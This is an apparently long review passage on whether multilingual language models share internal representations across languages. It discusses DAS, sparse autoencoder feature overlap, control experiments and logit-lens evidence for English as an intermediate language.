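Boguraev and colleagues call the mechanisms shared but also describe the sharing as graded, so "partly shared" seems a better description of their results. Language families do not explain the grading very well. Transfer within a family was significantly higher than transfer to all languages in 13 of 36 comparisons, none of them for filler–gap sentences. In mGPT, some languages were hubs, with high transfer both to and from other languages. These tended to be languages whose grammar resembles that of the others (correlations of 0.59 to 0.85), though with 7 to 13 languages this is only suggestive.

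A direction that works in two languages may also be only part of the mechanism. Boguraev and colleagues mention Arabic, which has a dual form for exactly two things. A direction learned from English singulars and plurals might fail on the dual, but that failure wouldn't show how the model represents it.

### Waking a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues argue that a swap can have the right effect for the wrong reason. Their example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

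$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The network carries $x$ to the output through $h_3$. The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second would affect the output, but it is zero for every input, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Swapping the component along the sum of the first two directions, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 5. The swap uses the difference in the first unit to activate the dormant second unit, so it does not locate where the network keeps $x$, although it appears to.

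They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and then has John giving something to somebody, the model can predict "Mary" as the next word. They used DAS to search for a direction representing the order of the two names, once in the neurons of a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task and once in the residual stream. They then removed the part of each direction that the next weight matrix maps to zero. The table shows how much the swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds, and how often it changed the answer.

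| Direction | Preference reduced by | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the effect in the feed-forward layer depended on a part of the direction that could not influence anything by itself. The residual-stream direction passed the same check, and Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to this problem.

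In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) deny that this is an illusion. They first argue that the check also rejects good directions. In the toy network, removing the ignored part of $h_3$ leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and they calculate that a swap along this remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5.

This calculation leaves the remainder shorter than length one, while the swap formula assumes a direction of length one. Rescaling the remainder removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the discrepancy larger. The output is then exactly 5, so $h_3$ passes the check. The misleading direction also passes, because everything that affects the output of a one-output network lies along a single line. The check therefore can't distinguish $h_3$ from the misleading direction in the toy network. It is more informative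 in GPT-2, where the layer writes to 768 dimensions.

Wu and colleagues' other points are more persuasive. They argue that if an intervention changes only 4.2% of the answers when the model gets 91.6% right, the search has failed, and they would conclude only that the layer holds little information about the order of the names. They also argue that log-odds can exaggerate an effect, since lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the log-odds without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component that changes the log-odds by half matters. In a second experiment, on recalling facts, they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction can only learn to return one answer, and say researchers should train on many examples and test on others.

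Testing in another language is a stricter version of that last requirement, but the danger remains. Suppose the last layer of Network C adds the outputs of the English and Italian blocks, "singular" or "plural", before the verb is selected. During an Italian sentence, the English block is empty. DAS, trained on English, may find a direction that is half in the English block and half in the common block, which the last layer doesn't read, because this direction works as well in English as the English block alone. In an Italian sentence, a swap along this direction takes the number from the common block and adds it, at half strength, to the empty English block. The verb shifts towards the other form, and the researcher sees partial transfer even though the network has no number direction that it normally uses in both languages. Removing the unread part of the direction exposes this, because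 the swap then still works in English but does nothing in Italian. A researcher who finds a transferable direction should therefore repeat Makelov and colleagues' check in the second language.

### Maps that can fit anything

DAS looks for variables after a rotation, which assumes that the network stores them along straight directions. Some evidence suggests that networks store certain concepts in other ways, so it is tempting to allow more flexible maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any invertible map is allowed, nearly any network matches any algorithm for the task it solves. The theorem assumes:

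- There are countably many possible inputs.
- No two inputs ever give the same hidden state.
- Every layer has hidden states that can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Under the second and third assumptions, an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. Each hidden state identifies its input, so the map can match each pair of base and source inputs to a state that produces the answer the algorithm would give.

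Sutter and colleagues show that this can also happen in practice. Using a flexible neural network as the map, they matched an algorithm for the task with the two names to untrained Pythia language models with 100% interchange accuracy. They could also match it to small trained models that never learned the task. A linear map gave more reasonable results. In a model with 410 million parameters, the map's accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. But it was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map can apparently learn a little of the task.

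This means that a sufficiently flexible map could find a common variable for English and Italian in Network A. Boguraev and colleagues avoid this problem as far as anyone can by using a single straight direction, which is about the least flexible map there is. They also test the direction on languages it was not trained on, and the theorem does not cover new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained their flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed.

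If a model represents number in both languages along the same curve, a search restricted to linear maps may miss it. Failing to find a shared direction is therefore weaker evidence than finding one. Sutter and colleagues admit that they have no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be, a problem researchers also had with probes.

### States the model never produces

An intervention combines parts of two hidden states and may create one that the model never produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. If all natural states lie within a circle of radius $r$, combining the horizontal coordinate of a state at the circle's far right with the vertical coordinate of one at its top gives a state $\sqrt2\,r$ from the centre, outside the circle. They also measured three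 common kinds of intervention, including a version of DAS, and found that all three moved hidden states away from the natural distribution.

Swapping internal states can produce a state the network would not normally reach, but this isn't always harmful. If later layers depend only on whether a value is positive, it makes no difference whether a swap leaves it at 4 or 5. But an unusual state can also activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which adding the average difference between two classes changes the decision as intended, but only through a unit that is inactive for every natural member of the intended class. When they move the patched state back among the natural ones, the effect disappears. They also show that a swap that looks harmless in one context can cause an error in another, and researchers can't test every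 context.

A partial remedy is to add a term to the DAS training objective that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this brought the patched states closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy. A smaller distance makes it less likely that a silent part becomes active, but this can still happen.

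When the source and target are in different languages, the distance also helps show whether the languages use the same values for number. If English and Italian do, replacing the number value in an English singular sentence with an Italian plural value should give a representation close to those of natural English plurals. If Italian values lie in a different range, the result will be far from them, even if the verb comes out plural.

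## Sparse features that fire in several languages

With distributed alignment search, researchers can only look for a variable they have already thought of, such as grammatical number. They can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without such a hypothesis. Each of the SAE's directions has an index, so a researcher can check which ones are active for an English sentence and which for its Italian translation. A direction that is active for both then counts as a shared representation, which makes sharing easy to count.

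### Counting shared features

A feature fires, or is active, when its entry in the SAE's code for an input is above zero. If $S_A$ is the set of features that fire on a sentence and $S_B$ the set that fire on its translation, the usual measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity, also called intersection over union:

$$J = \frac{|S_A\cap S_B|}{|S_A\cup S_B|}.$$

If ten features fire on each sentence and six of them fire on both, $J$ is 6/14, or 0.43. Some researchers instead report the shared fraction, which here is 6/10.

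The null baseline for the fraction of active features that two inputs share depends on how evenly the SAE uses its features. If feature $i$ fires on a proportion $p_i$ of inputs in both languages, two unrelated inputs share on average $\sum_i p_i^2$ active features, out of $\sum_i p_i$ active on each. Suppose 128 of 10,240 features fire on each input. If the SAE uses all the features equally often, the baseline is about 1%. If the same 100 features fire on every input and only the other 28 vary, it is about 78%.

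Overlap also doesn't measure how strongly a feature fires, so a feature can count as shared even if its values in the two languages are not interchangeable.

Counting features this way assumes that each feature represents the same property in both languages. Suppose a feature fires on plural subjects in English but on past-tense verbs in Italian. It will fire on both "The men were tired" and its translation, "Gli uomini erano stanchi", so the count will include it even though it represents a different property in each language. To check the assumption, a researcher has to test the feature on many sentences that have only one of the two properties, and then look at how it affects the output in each language.

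### Grammatical features in 23 languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for shared features of grammar in Llama 3, which was trained mainly on English text, and Aya 23, which was trained for 23 languages. Both models have 8 billion parameters.

1. They trained an SAE on the hidden states of each model's middle layer.
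2. For each language and each grammatical concept, such as gender or tense, they trained a linear probe on the same layer, using the sum of a sentence's hidden states.
3. With a fast approximation to activation patching, they estimated how much each SAE feature influenced each probe, and kept the 32 most influential.
4. They compared these sets of 32 across languages.

For some concepts the Jaccard similarity reached 50%, which means about 21 of the 32 features were the same. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. But some of the overlap is not specific to a concept. The sets of multilingual features for two different concepts overlapped by 13.9% on average, and those for masculine gender and singular number by 40.6%. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that many languages mark gender and number with the same word form.

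They then removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages. In Llama 3, the probes' average accuracy fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of these features had almost the same effect (64%). So the probes depend on a fairly small set of features that many languages share. But the researchers had selected these features for their influence on the probes, so the drop in accuracy isn't surprising. The experiment would have given the same result in the imagined Network C, where a probe can read a common block that the network ignores.

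The SAE's training text may also have inflated the overlap. The text came from the Pile, which is mostly English, and an SAE trained mostly on English is unlikely to learn features specific to Turkish or Chinese. It has to represent those languages with the features it has, and it loses whatever those features don't capture. When the researchers replaced Llama's hidden states with the SAE's reconstructions, the model kept 93% of its predictive ability in English but 81% in Chinese, measured relative to setting the hidden states to zero. Training the SAE on equal amounts of each language would make it more likely to learn language-specific features.

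Their better evidence comes from steering translations between English, French, German and Turkish. For each concept, they chose one multilingual feature by hand and set it to a multiple of its highest natural value while the model was translating. They then gave the translation to the unmodified model and used the probes to check whether the concept had changed, for example from present tense to past. For several concepts, changing one feature was often enough to change the concept in the translation, and it rarely changed the other concepts. Changing a feature in Network C's unread block could not have had this effect.

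The steering still doesn't show that feature values are interchangeable between languages, because the values used were far outside the normal range. On more natural sentences, the researchers had to tune these values for each concept and language. Some interventions failed or produced nonsense. Some features with a strong effect on a probe had no similar effect on the model's output, which is a good reason to measure effects on the output as well as on probes.

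### The opposite of "small"

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces features through a whole computation. The language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the SAE but learns to reproduce the output of the feed-forward layers instead of the hidden state. For each prompt, an attribution graph shows which features influenced one another and the answer.

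The three graphs have a similar structure. Features for antonyms and smallness lead to features for saying "large", while separate features track the language and select the word. Of the 27 features in the parts of the graph labelled multilingual, 20 fired on all three prompts. But after the researchers pruned each graph to its most influential features, only 10 of the 27 remained in all three. A feature can therefore fire in every language but matter in only some, and counting active features would not show this.

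They tested the three parts separately:

- Replacing the antonym features with synonym features taken from an English prompt made the model give a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using.
- Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat, again from English, made it give the opposite of "hot" in that language.
- Replacing the features for one language with those for another changed the language of the answer.

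The first two experiments move feature values from English prompts into French and Chinese ones, which Boguraev and colleagues did not do. General damage to the hidden state would not produce the correct French or Chinese word, so this is strong evidence that later layers can use the English features. One weakness is that the synonym features had to be six times as strong as in the prompt they came from. However, the model switched to a synonym at about four times the natural strength in all three languages, which is what we would expect if the languages use these features on a similar scale. The method also doesn't show how the antonym features produce "large", because those features work by changing what the attention heads attend to.

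To find out how common such features are, the researchers translated paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese and compared the sets of features that fired anywhere in each version. Their baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers overlapped more. Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts.

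The set of features that fire anywhere in a text grows with the text's length. If every feature fires on 1% of tokens at random, two unrelated texts have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.05 when each is ten tokens long, and about 0.76 when each is 200. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, noticed that the overlap between translations rose with length. They reasoned that either spurious firing was accumulating or the model was building up a fuller representation as it processed more text. They compared only the first sentences of English and French paragraphs, and then only the last, because these are about equally long. The last sentences overlapped more than the first when the paragraphs were translations, but less when they were unrelated.

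This is a good test because spurious firing should not raise one figure and lower the other. But it doesn't separate a sentence's meaning from its paragraph's topic, since by the last sentence the model already has information about the topic. Comparing different paragraphs on the same topic would help separate the two.

### Swapping features during mathematics problems

Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, measured overlap and interchangeability in five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. The models solved school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, writing out their reasoning in the language of each problem. Bogdanov and Huang kept only the problems that a model solved in all six languages. In each model, they studied the range of layers where CKA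 between languages was highest, which gave 78 layers across the five models.

They trained two SAEs for every layer. Both allow at most 128 features to fire at once, from a dictionary of 8,192 to 12,288. The baseline SAE learns only to rebuild hidden states. The other, which they call a geometry-invariant SAE, also has a contrastive loss that rewards it for giving similar codes to hidden states from the same problem:

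$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\sum_{j\in P_i}e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the codes for hidden states $i$ and $j$, divided by 0.1, and $P_i$ is the set of other hidden states from the same problem as $i$, in any language and at any position. The loss is low when a code resembles others from its own problem more than codes from other problems.

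To test interchangeability, they took hidden states from two languages' solutions to one problem, at the same number of tokens from the end. If $S$ is the set of features active in both and $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, the swap replaces the target's hidden state with

$$h_{\text{target}} + \sum_{j\in S}\left(z_j^{\text{source}} - z_j^{\text{target}}\right)d_j.$$

Everything the SAE fails to capture stays the same. They then measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed at the end of the reasoning, using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. Dividing the divergence by the number of swapped features gives the disruption per feature. The contrastive SAE wins at a layer if its disruption per feature is lower than the baseline's.

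| Model | Shared fraction, baseline SAE | Shared fraction, contrastive SAE | Average rise in CKA | Layers won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 16–67% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 24–69% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 1–17% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 85–94% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 9–39% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |

The contrastive SAE's codes had a higher CKA between languages at nearly every layer, which is unsurprising because its training rewards something very similar. However, the swaps became less disruptive at only half of the layers. Llama had the largest rise in CKA, but its swaps became less disruptive at fewer than half of its layers. Bogdanov and Huang conclude that geometric similarity cannot replace a test of interchangeability, and their results support this well.

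They also propose that the contrastive SAE helps when baseline sharing is moderate. It won at 20 of the 24 layers with a baseline shared fraction between 15% and 60%, at one of the 17 layers above that range, and at about half of those below it. But this pattern may only reflect differences between models, because the contrastive SAE won at every Qwen layer, whatever the baseline sharing. In their layer-by-layer results, all 20 wins in the moderate group were in the Qwen models and all four losses were in Phi. Above 60%, the one win was also in Qwen, and the 16 losses were all in Gemma.

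Dividing by the number of features can also create an apparent improvement when total disruption rises. At the layers with little sharing, the contrastive SAE raised total disruption from 0.20 to 0.30 on average, but it doubled the number of shared features, so disruption per feature fell slightly. In the moderate group, total disruption fell from 0.43 to 0.25.

#### Controls for the swaps

Bogdanov and Huang ran two controls on seven layers to rule out features that have no effect. One took the source values from a different problem, and the other shuffled the source values among the shared features. Both controls should be more disruptive than the real swap. They were more disruptive in 25 of 28 comparisons, though the differences were often small. In one Qwen3-4B layer, the baseline SAE's disruption per feature was 0.0088 for the real swap, 0.0114 for a different problem and 0.0127 for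 shuffled values.

The same-language control is less useful because it swaps a solution with itself, so its disruption is always zero. With the baseline SAE, swaps between languages changed Qwen's most likely next token in 13% to 38% of cases. It is hard to say whether that is a lot, because two solutions in different languages may be at different points in the argument when they are equally far from the end. Swapping between two different English solutions to the same problem would show how much disruption occurs without a change of language.

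Gemma's high overlap seems to have little to do with the problems. With the baseline SAE, values from a different problem were slightly less disruptive than values from the same one. Bogdanov and Huang explain that the model shares about 90% of its features regardless of the problem, which makes 90% roughly the null baseline. A mismatch of scale may have contributed. They trained the SAEs on hidden states with every coordinate rescaled to the same spread, but used unscaled states for the swaps. If a few raw coordinates are very large, they could activate much the same features on every input. When they repeated the swaps with rescaled states, they got no valid swaps for the Gemma layer, so they drew no conclusion about it. The verdicts stayed the same for the two Qwen layers but were reversed for three of the four Llama and Phi layers.

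Network A illustrates a further problem with the contrastive loss. The network keeps English and Italian in separate blocks, but the loss rewards features that read both blocks at once, because such features have the same value for a sentence and its translation. The real swap exchanges these equal values, so it changes nothing. Swapping in a value from another problem does change the output, because the feature's direction lies partly in the block that the network is using. Network A would therefore pass both the test and the different-problem control without using any one direction in both languages. The baseline SAE is safer evidence about the model, since nothing in its training rewards agreement between languages.

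Bogdanov and Huang also looked at what the most consistently shared features respond to. Most fire on the full stop or colon between the reasoning and the answer, or on the verb that introduces the answer, such as "is" in English and "ist" in German. This is unsurprising, because the researchers chose features by their activity on the last token before the answer. Since these features concern the layout of a solution, they are not evidence of shared arithmetic.

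### Different seeds, different dictionaries

All of these results use a particular SAE, and another SAE trained on the same model might have different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on identical data in identical order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder's weights and once using the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings agreed and both similarities were at least 0.7.

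By this standard, SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a small model, shared 42% of their 32,768 features, and SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their 131,000. The shared fraction was lower for SAEs with more features and higher for those trained longer. It was also lower for SAEs that limit how many features can fire at once, as Bogdanov and Huang's do, than for those that use the older penalty on the total size of the feature activations. Many of the unmatched features still had clear interpretations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the hidden states rather than a list of the features the model uses.

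*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) summarises two replies. Lan and colleagues found that the spaces spanned by different SAEs' features are similar even when the individual features are not. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that they cluster in small subspaces that recur across SAEs. On this view, the SAEs find the same subspace and divide it up differently. That supports claims about the subspace but not about a single numbered feature, because one SAE might have a feature for plurals in general where another has one for English plurals and one for Italian.

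Some of the instability also comes from too little training data. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of data and compared their features with those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of the features had a close match in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction was already good at 5 million, so good reconstruction does not show that the features are reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that more data makes two SAEs converge on the same features if, among other conditions, the best dictionary is unique except for the order of its entries. Nobody knows whether the best dictionary is unique in this sense for language models.

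Bogdanov and Huang trained their SAEs on far less data than this. Dividing their totals by the number of layers gives about 390,000 hidden states per layer for Qwen3-4B, 250,000 for Qwen3-1.7B, 120,000 for Gemma, 60,000 for Phi and 46,000 for Llama. The comparison is rough because they reused these hidden states many times and mathematics problems vary less than web text. But apart from Gemma, the models with the least data also had the least sharing, so Llama's 4–6% may result from too little SAE training data rather than from the model itself.

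The fraction of features that two languages share can also depend on the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Some of these features improved the smaller SAE, so it had missed something. They also trained a second SAE on the first one's feature directions and found that many features of a large SAE break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. For example, an "Italian plural" feature in a large dictionary might break down into "Italian" and "plural". The shared fraction would then fall as the dictionary grew, even though the model hadn't changed. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the size that suits the task, but no size is obviously right for measuring how much two languages share.

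Researchers who report feature overlap should therefore repeat the measurement with several seeds and dictionary sizes. They could also train one SAE on English alone and another on Italian alone, then match their features as Paulo and Belrose do. If the English and Italian SAEs match about as well as two English SAEs with different seeds, changing the language has not made the match worse. Network A would fail this test completely because its two languages share no directions.

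### Features in untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. They scored the features with the usual automatic method, in which a language model writes a label for a feature from text that activates it, then uses the label to recognise further examples. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. As a control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and scores fell to near chance.

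The random networks' features were simpler and tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas features in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs may well find learned features in trained models, but that a good average score doesn't establish this.

This objection is less damaging to multilingual features than to features in general. In a fully random network, the vectors for "men" and "uomini" are unrelated, so a feature would fire on both only by chance. Systematic overlap can come only from tokens that occur in both languages, such as names, digits and punctuation, or from general properties such as position in the text. Testing an untrained network therefore measures how much overlap comes from these sources, and any overlap above that level has to come from training. This control would be especially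 useful for Bogdanov and Huang's punctuation features, because a feature for the full stop could fire in English and French even if the model had learned nothing. This is less of a concern for Chinese, which normally uses a different character.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. In one version, they fixed the feature directions at random values and trained only the SAE's other parameters. In a "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The soft-frozen SAEs came close to normal ones on automatic labelling (0.88 against 0.90) and matched them on causal editing, where a researcher swaps features to change one fact, such as the country a city is in, without changing others.

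The soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any one direction perpendicular to that starting point, which leaves plenty of room for learning. SAEs with completely fixed directions scored 0.57 to 0.62 on causal editing, which is lower than the 0.72 to 0.74 for normal SAEs but still high for random directions. Korznikov and colleagues call their result a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs".

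With tens of thousands of features available, a researcher can probably find some that correlate with almost any property. Brinkmann and colleagues picked their steering features by hand from a large dictionary, so it would help to know how well the best features from a frozen SAE could steer the same translations. The researcher would have to search the frozen dictionary just as thoroughly, choosing features using one set of languages and testing them on another.

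## Language-neutral meaning or an English intermediate

Network B, the invented network that translates every input into English in its early layers, passes nearly all the tests so far. Evidence that languages share a representation therefore does not establish whether the network represents meaning in a language-neutral form or uses English as the link between languages. Bar-Hillel objected to the latter arrangement in rule-based translation.

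The two hypotheses predict different translation errors. Italian has "primavera" for the season and "molla" for the metal coil, and French has "printemps" and "ressort", but English uses "spring" for both. Network B translates the single word "molla" into French by first turning it into "spring", which loses the distinction, so it will sometimes write "printemps". A network with a neutral representation should not make this mistake. It should also keep the difference between "sei stanco" and "siete stanchi", which Network B loses because both become "you are tired" in English.

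An intermediate, English-leaning account is also possible. The middle layers might keep every distinction that Italian makes, including those that English doesn't, but place each concept closer to the English word for it than to any other word, because most of the training text was English.

### Reading a middle layer as words

Most of the evidence for an English intermediate comes from the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. Hidden states have the same number of dimensions at every layer, so a researcher can put any of them through the model's output step:

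1. Run the model on a prompt and store the last token's hidden state at a middle layer $\ell$.
2. Apply the normalisation that the model normally applies after its last layer. Call the result $\tilde h_\ell$.
3. Take the dot product of $\tilde h_\ell$ with the output vector $u_t$ of every token $t$ in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits.
4. Turn the scores into probabilities:

$$p_\ell(t) = \frac{e^{u_t\cdot\tilde h_\ell}}{\sum_s e^{u_s\cdot\tilde h_\ell}}.$$

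The likeliest token is the one the model would write if it skipped all its remaining layers.

The logit lens can only output tokens from the model's vocabulary. A language-neutral concept of a flower has no token of its own, so it must appear as "flower", "fleur", the Chinese "花" or something else. The softmax exponential then exaggerates small differences in similarity. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that hidden states in the largest Llama-2 model are about 90 units long and token vectors about 1.5 units long. If a hidden state had a cosine similarity of 0.13 with "flower" and 0.10 with "花", the lens would make "flower" about 60 times as probable, although the state leans only slightly towards English.

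The logit lens also assumes that middle layers use the same basis as the last one, which is often false, according to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026). The tuned lens corrects for this by applying a learned linear map and shift for each layer before the output step. But training fits this correction to the model's final output. If a middle layer holds an English word and the final output is Chinese, the tuned lens learns to translate the word, which hides the evidence of an English intermediate. Wendler and colleagues therefore use the uncorrected lens.

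### The detour through English

Llama-2's training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. Wendler and colleagues wanted to see which language its middle layers resemble, so they needed prompts with only one right continuation in each language. Their translation prompts give four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", for the model to translate. In two other tasks, the model repeats a word or fills in the word that a definition describes. For Chinese, they chose 139 single-token words with single-token English translations, so that they could read the probabilities of both words directly from the logit lens.

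For translation into Chinese, the model with 70 billion parameters went through three phases.

| Layers | Entropy of the lens's probabilities | Token energy | Likelier word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

An entropy of 15 bits would mean that all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, so the lens finds almost nothing in the first half of the network. Token energy, $E$, measures how far a hidden state points in directions that affect the scores of tokens:

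$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{average of } \cos^2(h, u_t) \text{ over all tokens } t}{\text{average of } \cos^2(u_s, u_t) \text{ over all pairs of tokens}}.$$

Because this is low in the middle layers, Wendler and colleagues infer that the lens misses most of the hidden state there. They conclude that the model works in a space of concepts rather than English words, but that these concepts are "biased toward English". In their terms, English is a semantic pivot rather than a lexical one.

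Low token energy doesn't rule out Network B, although this reading is sensible. A network that processes an English sentence also has to store its grammar, its topic and other things that don't affect the next word. Measuring token energy on purely English prompts would help, because if it is just as low there, it isn't evidence of a neutral representation. The choice of words also limits the experiment. "Flower" means almost the same as "fleur", so going through the English word would do no harm.

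Part of the detour through English may come from how the tokenizer splits words. When the model repeated a Chinese word, the probability of Chinese rose at about the same time as that of English, while in the other languages English rose first. Wendler and colleagues note that all their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian.

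### Whole sentences and other models

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for a stronger role for English, with models making their key decisions in a space closest to English whatever the input and output languages. They had four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether the lens showed each word's English equivalent in earlier layers. For Mandarin, it did so for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual of the four. The Mandarin figures are the clearest evidence because shared spellings, such as "water" in Dutch and English, can't inflate them.

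Nouns and verbs usually appeared in English first, while grammatical words often did not. When Llama wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, "eau", "lac" and "soleil" first appeared as English words, but "du" and "le" did not. A network that translated whole sentences into English would presumably produce the English grammatical words too. However, the lens could easily have missed "du" because it has no single-word English equivalent.

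Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards topics, such as animals, by adding a vector computed from example sentences. Vectors from English sentences worked best, even when the model was writing in another language and could be steered with a vector from that language instead. They reason that if the space were universal, vectors from every language should work equally well.

However, a clean pivot makes the same prediction. In Network B's middle layers, Dutch sentences about animals have the same hidden states as their English translations, so the two vectors would be identical. The English advantage therefore counts against both extremes and fits the English-leaning account, unless it is only noise. A model trained on less Dutch than English may represent Dutch sentences less accurately, so a vector from ten of them would be a worse estimate of the same direction. To check this,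 a researcher could add Dutch sentences until more of them no longer improve the vector, then see whether the English vector still does better.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, found no clear English advantage in a similar experiment. They changed the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text using a vector, the difference between the hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" or for the corresponding Spanish or Chinese words. In Llama-3, the English vector worked about as well as the one from the text's own language. They hypothesize that a model represents inputs with similar meanings close together in a common space, the hub, and that its dominant language scaffolds this space, meaning that the lens can partly decode the hub into that language.

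In the middle layers of Llama-2 and Llama-3, which are mainly English models, hidden states for Chinese text were closer to English tokens than to Chinese ones. In those of Baichuan-2, a mainly Chinese model, hidden states for English text were closer to Chinese tokens. BLOOM's training data are more balanced, and no language was clearly closest in its middle layers, where the nearest tokens were mostly symbols without a clear meaning. BLOOM's hidden states were still more similar for translations than for unrelated sentences, so languages can apparently share a representation that doesn't resemble any of them. But the lens is known to work badly on BLOOM, so these results are only weak evidence that BLOOM has no dominant internal language.

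Wu and colleagues also applied the lens to Python code. After a comma in a list of numbers, Llama-2's middle layers were closer to "and" than to the program's next token. The model plausibly represents something like "another item follows", for which "and" is the nearest word. It seems unlikely that it translates its Python into English. Likewise, "flower" could be the nearest word to a language-neutral meaning.

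The favoured language can vary within one model. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, studied LLM-jp, which was trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese. In its middle layers, English was more likely than Japanese when the task was in French, but Japanese was more likely when the same task was in Chinese. This would not happen if the model used a single fixed pivot language. Shared characters may explain some of the preference for Japanese, since the Japanese and Chinese words for "principle", the paper's example, start with the same character.

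### A push towards English words

The lens may also reflect the language the model is about to write in, rather than the language of the concept. Suppose a middle layer's hidden state is $c + e$, where $c$ is a language-neutral concept and $e$ raises the scores of English words in general. The score of "flower" is then $u_{\text{flower}}\cdot c + u_{\text{flower}}\cdot e$. Even if $c$ contributes equally to the scores of "flower" and "花", $e$ gives "flower" the higher score.

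Qian and Scherrer found evidence of such a push in *Language Defaults Before Content* (November 2026). They took texts that a model translates well from Hindi into English, for example, but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. They then copied the hidden state of the prompt's last token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. As controls, they copied the state for an unrelated text or the average state over many texts.

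In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying the last token's state at layer 16 switched most outputs to English. The states from the matching text and the unrelated text both raised similarity to the correct English translation by 28.5 points. The matching state first did better at layer 17, where it raised similarity by 36.1 points, compared with 31.8 for the unrelated one. So the last token carried a signal to write English one layer before it carried the content. Qwen3.5-9B showed the same order, and so did Llama-3.1-8B, though less sharply.

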